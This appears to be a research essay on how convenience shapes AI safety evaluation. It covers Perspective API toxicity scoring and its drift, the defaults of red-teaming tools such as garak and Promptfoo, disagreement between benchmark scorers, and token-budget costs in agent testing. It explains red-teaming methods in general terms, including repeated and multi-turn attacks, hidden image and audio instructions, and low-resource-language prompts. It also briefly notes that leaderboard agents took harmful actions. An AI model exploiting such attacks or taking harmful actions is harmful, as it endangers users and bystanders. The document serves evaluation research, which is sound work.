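Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgments. Three of them judged 100 documents from the web and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. Agreement was 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2, so the tool was less reliable on machine-written text, the kind the benchmark needed it to score.

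### Was it convenience?

Hartmann and colleagues give several reasons for Perspective's popularity. It was free, and researchers could ask for a larger quota. It accepted raw sentences and returned one simple score in about 100 milliseconds. Google's name gave it credibility, as did its use by the *New York Times*. In a press release, Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, a broad test suite from Stanford, used Perspective, anyone who wanted to compare results with earlier work had a reason to use it too.

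This list is the reviewers' own explanation, and they acknowledge that their account of how the standard sustained itself rests on qualitative evidence. The papers that adopted Perspective give more direct evidence. Gehman and colleagues write that they relied on Perspective because the scale of their data, at least 80 gigabytes in one analysis, "prevents human annotations of toxicity". That is their stated reason for using an automatic scorer instead of people, but it doesn't explain why they chose Perspective. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, presents its use of Perspective as following "the previous studies". Because the interface rejected empty text, the paper gave empty continuations a toxicity of zero, on the grounds that they could represent a chatbot declining to respond.

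*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, explains that the team chose Perspective because other researchers had analysed it thoroughly and its limitations were well known. They preferred it to newer classifiers that might have been better but were largely unproven. This is a good scientific reason, although researchers probably studied Perspective so much partly because it was free and widely used. Convenience more clearly affected how HELM defined toxicity. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a precise definition, in part because the team measured toxicity the same way across very different tasks "to ensure scalability".

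Perspective also had merits. Hartmann and colleagues found that, in tests on representative samples of social media posts, it detected hate speech poorly but still beat the academic models. Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and research papers. It also reported that Perspective had scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and then ran a public competition to reduce this kind of bias. Rieder and Skop describe such openness as exceptional among the moderation tools of large internet companies. Hartmann and colleagues add that the amount of criticism partly reflects how much there was to inspect, and doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors.

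Researchers also have a reason besides cost to avoid human raters. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that reading large amounts of toxic text can cause lasting psychological harm. Some researchers might therefore have used software even if human ratings had been free.

There is strong evidence that convenience led researchers to automatic scoring, because some of them say so. The evidence that it led them to Perspective is weaker. Their choices fit that explanation, but quality, reputation and comparability with earlier studies could also explain them. Habit seems to have kept Perspective in use after its problems were public. In early 2023, *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins) reported "troubling shortcomings" in Perspective and compared it with a low-effort alternative, a prompted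 GPT-3. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) still used Perspective, along with the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, to compare versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral.

### What the scores missed

Some of the worst results came from using the toxicity score to measure something else. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais and colleagues, who compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgements of political incivility. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil) with recall (the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flags):

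F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Perspective scored at most 0.33 at any threshold, where a perfect classifier would score 1. A program that flagged every tweet would also score 0.33 if a fifth of the tweets were uncivil. But Jigsaw had not designed the tool to detect incivility, which can be politely worded, so this result is better evidence about the choice of proxy than about how well Perspective detected toxicity.

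Other errors concerned toxicity itself. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that a short English sentence scored 0.10 when it contained a Hindi insult and 0.97 when it contained the equivalent English one. Harmless words could also raise the score, as "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it was. Jigsaw has since retrained the system and lists Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, among its 18 languages, so recent versions may do better. With the version that Ghosh and colleagues tested, though, a chatbot that insulted Indian users in Hindi could have looked safer than one that used milder insults in English.

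### Silent retraining

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slang and coded insults change. But users could not choose an older version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. The same text could therefore get a different score from one year to the next without the researcher knowing why.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. Perspective had rated 21,744 of the prompts toxic in 2020, but it now rated only 11,676 toxic, although the text was identical. They report a fall of 49%, but the two counts imply 46%. The rescoring also moved 232 prompts from non-toxic to toxic.

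Many studies kept the 2020 labels for the prompts but scored new continuations with the current version of the Perspective API. Their "toxic" prompts therefore included thousands that the current version scored as non-toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that mixing versions made models look less toxic than scoring both prompts and continuations with the same version.

They also rescored the stored output of all 37 models then in HELM. On its main toxicity metric, the share of continuations rated toxic, 13 models got a new value and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. HELM had been running for only about six months. HELM scored each model when it was added and did not update the result. Newer versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, so models added later had an advantage that a reader could have mistaken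 for progress in safety.

The effect on the HELM ranking was limited, however. Apart from text-curie-001, no model moved more than five places, and the least toxic models stayed near the top, so someone using the ranking to pick a model with low toxicity would have made much the same choice before and after. The effect on research into reducing toxicity could be greater. One technique, UDDIA, had an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2% when it was published, but the same output scored 23.6% a few months later. A new method could have appeared to beat the published figure by almost ten points without being any better than UDDIA.

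### When one tool filters, labels and grades

Researchers often used Perspective to remove toxic text from a model's training data, to label examples for training other classifiers, and to grade the resulting model. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this repeated use hides Perspective's errors. If Perspective misses a Hindi insult, the insult stays in the training data, the model learns it, and Perspective gives it a low toxicity score when the model repeats it. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text about gay people, the filter removes that text, and a model that avoids the subject gets a better grade.

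Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested part of this loop in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained one model on a large collection of web pages and others on versions filtered with Perspective. They say they chose Perspective because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. Training on the 22% of documents that passed the strictest filter cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 17%, and adding two further methods cut it to 1%.

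They then had people rate samples of the output. On average, human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective's scores, so the models had become less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, the raters judged that most of the continuations Perspective still scored above 0.75 were not toxic. In the output of the model with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

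The share of false alarms can rise no matter how a developer reduces toxicity, so a rise doesn't by itself prove that the evaluation was circular. Suppose a scorer flags 90 toxic replies and 10 harmless ones. If a developer eliminates 85 of the toxic replies by any method, false alarms go from 10% of the flags to two-thirds. The rise does mean that the score becomes less useful as a model improves, and that a developer who keeps trying to lower it will increasingly be removing harmless text.

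The clearest sign of a shared bias concerns dialect. Welbl and colleagues gave the model with the strictest filter the beginnings of tweets in African-American English and in a variety associated with white Americans. Perspective gave the continuations toxicity probabilities of 22% and 14%, respectively, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in samples of 100 from each group. Filtering had also made the model worse at predicting text in both varieties, and more so in African-American English. An evaluator who looked only at the toxicity score would have seen a large improvement and missed this decline.

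Welbl and colleagues found these problems because they paid for human ratings and tested language coverage separately. They describe automatic scoring as a "low-cost" first indication and argue that human judgement must ultimately define the benefits. Their study supports using Perspective as a rough guide to average toxicity, but not as the only measure of a model it helped to filter.

### The shutdown and the replacements

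Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and is not offering direct help with migration. After 31 December, researchers will no longer be able to follow Pozzobon and colleagues' main recommendation, to rescore old and new text with the same version of the API before comparing them.

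To limit the loss, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts and records when Perspective scored each text, because the service never provided a version number. It contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. Researchers can use the archive to check how closely a new classifier matches Perspective on old text, but not to score a new model's output, so future models can't be added to the old rankings on equal terms.

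Several replacements are available, and they differ in how much of the old dependence they repeat:

- **OpenAI's moderation service** comes closest to repeating it. It is free, it has a fixed set of 13 categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind the name that users call. OpenAI also develops language models, so it would be grading its own products and those of its competitors.
- **Detoxify** is an open classifier that researchers can download, so no company can withdraw or silently change their copy. But its developers trained it on Jigsaw's public data, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of intent. It covers only seven languages. Even the usual threshold has carried over, since a reply to a user's question on GitHub recommends 0.7 as a starting point.
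- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are open-weight language models that judge text against a written policy. An evaluator can say exactly what should count as harmful, but two evaluators with different policies will get results that are not comparable.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier is both reproducible and clear about what it measures, two of the ten requirements they propose for shared measurement tools. This seems too pessimistic about the open-weight models. Hartmann and colleagues object that researchers don't keep careful track of the policy prompts, which is a fault in how people use the models. A group that saves its copy of the model and publishes the full policy and settings can repeat its measurement years later, whatever the developer does. The group would still need to compare the model's verdicts with human ratings.

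The shutdown will also provide better evidence of how much convenience mattered. If researchers switch to whichever free service is easiest to connect, or stop measuring toxicity altogether, the metrics will have changed after the tools did. But toxicity testing could also decline because researchers reasonably decide that other harms now deserve more attention. HELM found very little toxic output in realistic tasks as early as 2022.

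## Default settings in red-teaming tools

Perspective handled only the scoring stage of a safety test, while an automated red-teaming tool handles nearly every stage. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. The tool sends the model under test, called the target, a set of prompts meant to make it misbehave. It may send each prompt several times or hold a conversation over several turns. A scorer then judges the replies, and the tool summarises the verdicts, usually as an attack success rate.

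Developers of red-teaming tools choose default prompts, a number of attempts, a scorer and a summary, so a user can run a test without deciding any of them. Users can change most of these defaults, but doing so well takes time and some expertise. *Getting started*, the setup guide for the red-teaming tool Promptfoo, recommends that users who are unsure which tests to select keep the default set.

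### What runs by default

garak is a free tool from NVIDIA with more than 190 tests. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists the defaults of a second tool. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* covers a third, which the software company built on garak and has released only as a preview.

| Default | garak | Promptfoo | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | All tests that the developers mark as active | A preset selection | Eight harm categories |
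| Language | English | English | English, plus a translation into Mandarin Chinese |
| Media | Text | Text | Text |
| Turns | Mostly one prompt and one reply | None of the methods labelled multi-turn | Separate prompts, which the last attack method adapts to earlier replies |
| Attempts | Five replies per prompt, with a soft limit of 256 prompts per test | Five prompts per test, plus altered versions | Two replies per prompt |
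| Scorer | The main scorer for each test, with a cut-off of 0.5 | An OpenAI model, which also writes the prompts | A model that the user supplies |

Some other tools run longer conversations. Giskard's multi-turn tests stop after 10 turns by default and LangWatch's after 30, while Strands Agents allows at most 50. A model that first gives in to an attack on turn 20 would pass a 10-turn test but fail a 30-turn one.

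garak's developers explain several of their defaults by speed. Many tests have extra scorers besides the main one, and the developers describe running only the main scorer as "fast" and running them all as "thorough". The fast option is the default. Even so, a default run can take garak 80,000 or more requests to the target, which often means days and sometimes weeks if it sends them one at a time. Users in a hurry can ask for fewer replies per prompt, though the developers recommend at least two because a single reply can miss behaviour that appears only now and then. Users can also lower the limit on prompts, which makes the results less accurate.

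A 2025 list from NVIDIA marks 76 of 156 garak tests as defaults. Of the other 80, 28 are full-length versions, most of which have a shorter version that runs by default. Three more would generate new prompts for the target, but garak instead sends prompts stored from earlier attacks. Using stored prompts saves computation but may miss weaknesses that only an attack tailored to the target would find.

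garak's developers considered importance as well as speed when choosing which tests run by default. They sort the tests into tiers of importance, which they jokingly call garak's "convenient way" to answer people who don't want to tie up a processor for long. A test ranks higher if failing it could let an attacker exploit a real system, and the developers do not count making a model "say rude things" as a security problem. Only one of the eight tests based on RealToxicityPrompts therefore runs by default, and those for threats and attacks on identity are left out. These omissions reflect a judgement about what the tool is for, and someone who treats a garak run as a general safety test adopts that judgement, perhaps without knowing it.

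At Promptfoo, access to models influenced the choice of scorer. A single setting determines which model both writes the attacks and grades the replies, and the default is an OpenAI model. The developers recommend this default because other companies, such as Anthropic, may disable the accounts of users who generate harmful test prompts. They also say that most models people run on their own machines write poor attacks. As with OpenAI's moderation service, an OpenAI model may therefore be grading the company's own products.

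PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming tool, has a ready-made test for seven kinds of harm: hate, unfairness, violence, sexual content, harassment, misinformation and information leaks. All seven run by default. The developers describe the test as a way to get "a quick idea about model behavior". If the user doesn't supply a scorer, PyRIT combines Microsoft's own content filter with a check for refusals.

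### How attempts change the attack success rate

The same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers give this as the reason for collecting several replies to each prompt. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the formula for toxicity probability in RealToxicityPrompts applies here too, with n attempts in place of 25 continuations:

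chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Against the same model, an attack that works 2% of the time has a 4% chance of working at least once in two attempts, 10% in five and 87% in 100.

The number of attempts affects the result only if the evaluator counts a prompt as broken once any attempt succeeds, as Red Hat does. An evaluator who instead reports the share of all replies that were harmful would get about 2% however many attempts they made. Both figures are commonly called "attack success rate".

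Real attempts are not fully independent, because some prompts work far better than others. As a result, the number of attempts per prompt can change which of two models has the higher failure rate. Suppose model A always fails on 10 of 100 prompts and never on the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt. With one attempt per prompt, A fails on 10% of prompts and B on about 2%. With ten attempts, A still fails on 10%, but B fails at least once on about 18%.

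| | Prompts broken after 1 attempt | Prompts broken after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 2% | 87% |

Model B looks five times safer than Model A in the test with fewer attempts, but almost nine times less safe in the test with more. The appropriate number of attempts depends on the threat. The first test is closer to the risk from a curious teenager who asks once or twice, while the second is more relevant to a criminal, who can write a program that asks hundreds of times.

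Two attack success rates are comparable only if the evaluators made the same number of attempts, counted them the same way, used prompts that represent the same harms, and used a scorer that is equally accurate on both models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 10% of prompts. The scorer wrongly flags 2% of the first model's safe replies and 12% of the second's, perhaps because the second explains its refusals at length. If the scorer also flags every harmful answer, the reported rates are 11.8% and 20.8%, instead of 10% for both.

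Published rates often fail to meet these conditions. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that some attack-success metrics counted every successful attack, while others removed duplicates, graded severity or measured how much a defence had helped. Results from a single tool can also be incomparable. DefectDojo, which collects findings from security tools, does not convert PyRIT's numerical scores into severity ratings. Its developers explain that users set up the scorers separately for each campaign, so the scales differ between runs.

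The tools also differ in how they treat technical failures. If the target returns an error code, Red Hat's software counts the prompt as refused without running the scorer. DefectDojo's developers reason that an unfinished attack reveals nothing about the target. Suppose 100 prompts produce 10 harmful answers, 70 refusals and 20 errors. The attack success rate is 10% if errors count as refusals and 12.5% if the evaluator leaves them out. Red Hat's rule makes sense when a safety filter blocks a request by returning an error, but it would also make a target look safe when its server is merely overloaded.

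### How much the scorer matters

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* examines why five benchmarks disagree even though they all take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. Khan and Hadfield-Menell split each benchmark into a set of prompts and a scorer, then combined every set with every scorer. They tested 13 open-source models: four standard chat models, three versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and six that other people had trained further, for example on finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers rated the same answers.

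The last column of the table shows what share of the answers to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions, each scorer judged unsafe.

| Benchmark | Judge model | What the scorer looks for | Average score on its own prompts | ForbiddenQuestions answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | 0.20 | 12% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | How far the answer violates a policy | 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 29% |
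| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Any ethical concern | 0.57 | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | 0.21 | 45% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 0.97 | 97% |

Depending on the scorer, an evaluator could report that 12% or 97% of the same answers were unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer flagged nearly everything, whichever prompts it received, so its scores hardly distinguished one model from another. Even the three scorers that used the same judge model ranged from 29% to 45%, which suggests that the judge's instructions also affect the result.

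Khan and Hadfield-Menell then measured how far a model's unsafe rate moved when they changed either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorer changes and 9.9 for prompt changes. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models. The researchers call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. The difference was smaller among the four standard chat models. The study did not separate the effect of the judge model from that of its instructions or its scale.

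Scorers with strict rules gave steadier results. The JailbreakBench scorer varied by 0.056 across prompt sets, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Scorers disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's prompts. HarmEval's developers selected these with Perspective, a free scoring tool, at a threshold of 0.7. Khan and Hadfield-Menell think this favoured prompts that sounded toxic over prompts whose answers are clearly safe or unsafe. If they are right, Perspective made the results of a later benchmark less reliable, even though that benchmark uses a different scorer.

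The choice of scorer affected a model's rank more in the middle of the rankings than at either end. These rankings exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Google's Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the models with their refusals removed were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model ranged over nine positions, and a medical model and another finance model each ranged over six. A bank could rely on any of these scorers to rule out the worst models, but two of them might give opposite answers about which of two middling finance models is safer.

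Agreement also varied by type of harm. For each harm, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models with how similarly a single benchmark ranked them on that harm and on others. If the benchmarks measure fraud, two fraud scores from different benchmarks should agree more closely than a fraud score and a violence score from the same benchmark. Only four of the ten categories passed this test, all by small margins. Fraud passed, with a correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 within them. Privacy failed badly, with 0.29 and 0.69, so a model's privacy score depended more on which benchmark the evaluator used than on anything specific to privacy. Political campaigning and the category that covers hate, harassment and violence also failed badly.

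These results make the default scorer an important choice, and it is one that a user of garak or Promptfoo never has to make.

### Harms, languages and media outside the defaults

Privacy is missing from the eight harm categories that Red Hat's assessment tests by default, although users can add their own. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on ten policies with 25 prompts each. On average, the models gave safe answers to 95.7% of the prompts about misinformation, but to only 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation. Weighting the two equally gives an average of 60%, so omitting privacy could change a summary score considerably. Contreras works for a company that sells such evaluations and used its own automated scorer. Benchmarks agree poorly about privacy, so another test might produce a very different figure.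 That disagreement also suggests a scientific reason to leave privacy out of a standard set, since a privacy violation is harder to define than a recipe for a bomb.

Language is a clearer case, because some developers know that their default misses failures. Promptfoo's developers suggest testing in languages with less training data, such as Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, and write that this "often reveals safety vulnerabilities that are well-defended in English". The default is still only English, and they don't say why. Cost is a likely reason, since each added language requires another set of tests, but the developers may also expect most users to build products in English.

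garak can translate its tests, with limitations that its developers set out in garak's *Translation Support*. The user needs either an account with a translation service or a translation model on their own machine, and translation can make a run much slower. Many of the scorers are English models. An evaluator who tests a Japanese chatbot may therefore have to translate its replies back into English before scoring them, and a mistranslation could change the verdict.

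Red Hat's default assessment includes translated prompts, which require the software to download a translation model. For networks without internet access, Red Hat tells users either to download the model in advance or to skip the translated prompts. Skipping them can make the target look safer. The assessment tries each attack method only on prompts that earlier methods failed to break, and it counts a prompt as broken if any method succeeds. Leaving out a method can therefore only lower the attack success rate or leave it unchanged, barring chance variation. Even the full assessment translates prompts only into Chinese, which has far more training data than the languages Promptfoo's developers recommend.

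The same preference for English is common across the field. Solanke found that 165 of the 195 safety benchmarks, or 85%, were in English only. Beyond safety, *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 benchmarks, which found that coverage still heavily favoured English despite investments of tens of millions of dollars between 2021 and 2024. The paper also describes building separate tests for each language as costly.

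Images and sound get less attention still. garak has tests that hide instructions in images and in audio, but both are off by default. The audio test needs extra software and is in the lowest tier, while the image test is in the second tier, alongside many tests that do run. Leaving both off makes sense for text-only models, which can't take either test, but anyone testing one of the many current models that accept images and audio has to know the tests exist and switch them on. According to Contreras, the vast majority of more than 200 known safety evaluations cover only text.

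### The case for the defaults

Contreras points out that many teams that build AI products have no safety specialist. Without a ready-made test, some of them would run none. A failure that a default test finds is a real failure, but a pass is weaker evidence, especially when the test uses few prompts. A model that fails on 20% of prompts has a 33% chance of passing all five of Promptfoo's default prompts for a given harm (0.8^5). Passing all five rules out only failure rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. Passing all the prompts in a 256-prompt garak test rules out rates above about 1%, with the same confidence. Both figures assume that the prompts are a fair sample of what attackers would try and that the scorer makes no mistakes.

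Defaults also make tests easier to repeat, but the results of two default runs are not always comparable. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains how to reduce a run to one score between 1 and 5. The developers say users should compare these scores only between runs with the same version and settings, and garak prints a code that helps users check this. They expect the same model to score worse on newer versions. They warn users never to rely on the score in place of the full report. The score includes only the top two tiers, so a failure on the audio test would not affect it. Promptfoo and Red Hat use a model to write their prompts, so two default runs may contain different prompts unless the user saves and reuses the first set.

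Wide use of the same default settings helps evaluators compare results, but it also gives their tests the same gaps. If ten companies test their chatbots in English with the same scorer, their results don't show how the chatbots behave in Swahili. Changing the settings can't fix every gap. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that standard tests are fast and reproducible, but object that red teaming stops once harmful content appears, without testing whether a person could do more harm with that content than with a search engine. They propose experiments in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. Because these can take months, they also suggest using benchmark scores to predict the results for new models and running the experiments only as spot checks.

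The evidence that convenience shaped these defaults varies in strength. garak's developers name speed as the advantage of using a single scorer per test, which comes close to documenting why they chose it. Promptfoo cites both the risk of losing an account and the concern about quality as reasons for recommending OpenAI's model. Red Hat documents a technical obstacle to translated tests, but not how many users skip them. The defaults consistently favor English and text, but the makers' expectations about their users could also explain this.

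None of this shows how often evaluators keep the defaults, and a default can distort the evidence only if they do. Evaluators could make this easy to check by publishing their settings with their results. Those using garak could start by publishing the code that identifies comparable runs.

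## What compute cost leaves untested

A thorough safety test differs from a quick one mainly in how much computation it uses. For a chat test, the extra computation may cost a few dollars. An agent that works on one task for hours can cost hundreds of dollars per attempt, so evaluators have to choose between adding tasks, repeating them and letting the agent work for longer.

### The price of a test

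Evaluators who pay for a model by the token can estimate the cost of a test as follows:

cost = (items × repeats × tokens per attempt × price per token) + scoring

Suppose a test has 500 items and the model gets five attempts at each. At 1,000 tokens per attempt and $2 per million tokens, the 2,500 attempts cost $5. If the model works as an agent and uses a million tokens per attempt, the same number of attempts costs $5,000.

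*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of running nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Cost also depended on the scaffold. On one web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold cost $171 and $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

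PaperBench costs more per attempt because the agent has to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch, including its experiments. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues estimated in *PaperBench* (2025) that a 12-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1 cost $400, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading by another model added $66 per paper. The table gives approximate costs from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

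| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | One agent, 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software repairs | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, 165 research questions | $8–$2,829 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | One agent, 20 papers, code only | $4,200 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers, full replication | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, nine benchmarks | $40,000 |

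These are all capability tests, which measure what a model can do, not whether it behaves safely. The leaderboard's scores did not reveal harmful actions that the team later found in the transcripts. Capability tests still affect safety decisions, because developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by what it can do. Starace and colleagues suggest using PaperBench to measure autonomy under the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a test understates a model's ability, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Tests of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it harms bystanders, also need rollouts, so they have the same costs.

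### Skipped runs and a cheaper PaperBench

Kapoor and colleagues report that they did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, which was over their budget.

Many other combinations are missing from the leaderboard. Later data in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) list 287 tested pairs of model and scaffold across the nine benchmarks. There would be 438 if every model on a benchmark had been run with every scaffold used on it, so about a third are missing. Kapoor and colleagues attribute some of the gaps to cost, but a larger budget would not have filled all of them immediately. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for its highest tier of customers, and going above it required special approval. Starace and colleagues could not finish testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet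 because Anthropic limited how fast they could send requests.

Making a test cheaper can reduce what it measures, as PaperBench Code-Dev shows. In the full test, software runs the agent's code on a fresh machine, and the grader checks whether the results match the paper. Code-Dev skips both steps, and the grader only reads the code. Starace and colleagues write that they designed it partly to "address the issue of cost" and to make the test accessible to more groups. According to Hugging Face's overview, many groups could not afford the full version.

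PaperBench Code-Dev and the full PaperBench measure noticeably different things. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. The correlation between its two sets of scores was only 0.48, so the Code-Dev scores accounted for about 23% of the variation in the full-test scores (0.48²). Starace and colleagues call Code-Dev a noisy, preliminary indication. Code-Dev also leaves out much of what makes PaperBench relevant to safety, because it doesn't test whether an agent can run experiments and fix them when they fail, which research without supervision requires.

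Other researchers have cut the test further. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), a study of how to help agents replicate papers, used a small subset of Code-Dev and stopped each run after an hour "for efficiency and cost control". It justified the limit with the PaperBench finding that agents improved little after the first hour. The limit was reasonable for comparing agents in 2025, but an evaluator making a safety decision about a newer model would have to check whether that finding still holds.

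Saving money doesn't have to distort a test. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt, so Starace and colleagues tested several models as graders by comparing their verdicts with human ones. o1 cost $830 per paper and scored 0.84 on F1, a measure of accuracy, while the smaller o3-mini cost $66 and scored 0.83. They chose o3-mini, knowing from the comparison that it was almost as accurate as o1.

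### How long the agent may work

An agent that reaches its token budget gets a failing score, even if it would have solved the task with more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, measures how much the budget matters for hacking tasks. It reports a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The leading models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

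Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget rules out the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. About 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

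A low token budget can also hide how fast AI is improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which means the time horizon doubles in about five-eighths of the time. An evaluator who keeps an old budget so results stay comparable may therefore underestimate both the newest models and the pace of progress.

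The larger budget can be expensive. AISI's hacking suite has 71 tasks, and the institute gave each model five attempts per task. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, those 355 attempts would cost up to $1,775 per model with the small budget and $35,500 with the large one.

More tokens do not improve performance on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside hacking, with much larger token budgets than evaluators normally use.

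| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
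| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. HealthBench started with a tiny budget, and its score still rose almost not at all. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two more problems solved.

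Some of the gains also depended on how McFadyen and colleagues ran the test. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and a task counted as solved if any of them was correct. In half the runs, the agent learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. This feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked, but not for a user who asks a factual question and can't check the answer.

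Testing agents on a small budget could bias comparisons between attack and defence by underestimating attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents solved more hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark when they had a larger budget. On a defensive benchmark, where agents investigated an attack by searching security records, a larger budget did not reliably help. Agents often spent the extra money on further searches after they had missed the key clue.

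A consistent pattern suggests that cost explains small token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues say that few studies test a wide range of budgets and that doing so is costly. But AISI has given a statistical reason, rather than cost, for its 2.5-million-token limit. It says that without the limit, models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon, though it has also published estimates at 50 million tokens. Extra compute may also fail to improve results, which gives evaluators another reason not to pay for it. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, though they tested older models and varied only the amount of reasoning, not the total budget.

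### Whether the model succeeds every time

A single attempt at each task gives an average success rate, but many safety requirements apply every time. A company that requires its agent to ask before deleting files needs to know how often the agent will ask on all of the next 100 occasions. The usual metric for this is pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the success rates on the individual tasks, then:

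pass^k = average of p₁^k, p₂^k, p₃^k, …

Pass^k can differ from the average success rate raised to the power k. Suppose two models each succeed on 90% of attempts. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^4 is 0.9^4, or 66%. The second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^4 is 90%. Running each task only once would not reveal this difference.

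Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four similar versions. Each model answered each question six times, and the researchers calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be correct:

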